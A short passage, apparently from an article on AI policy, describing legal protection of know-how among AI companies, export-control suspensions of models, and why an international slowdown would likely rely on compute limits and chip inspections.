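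American companies also protect know-how in court. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. The US government has also restricted access to finished models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Restricting a model can make distillation harder even for a rival with plenty of researchers and chips.

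Some experts told Nolan that an international slowdown would need something like nuclear arms control, with inspections and limits on all parties. Such an agreement would probably have to limit compute even if researchers were scarcer than compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use but can't easily check what a researcher works on. Limits on researchers would also become less effective if AI systems took over more of the research, but those systems would still need chips.
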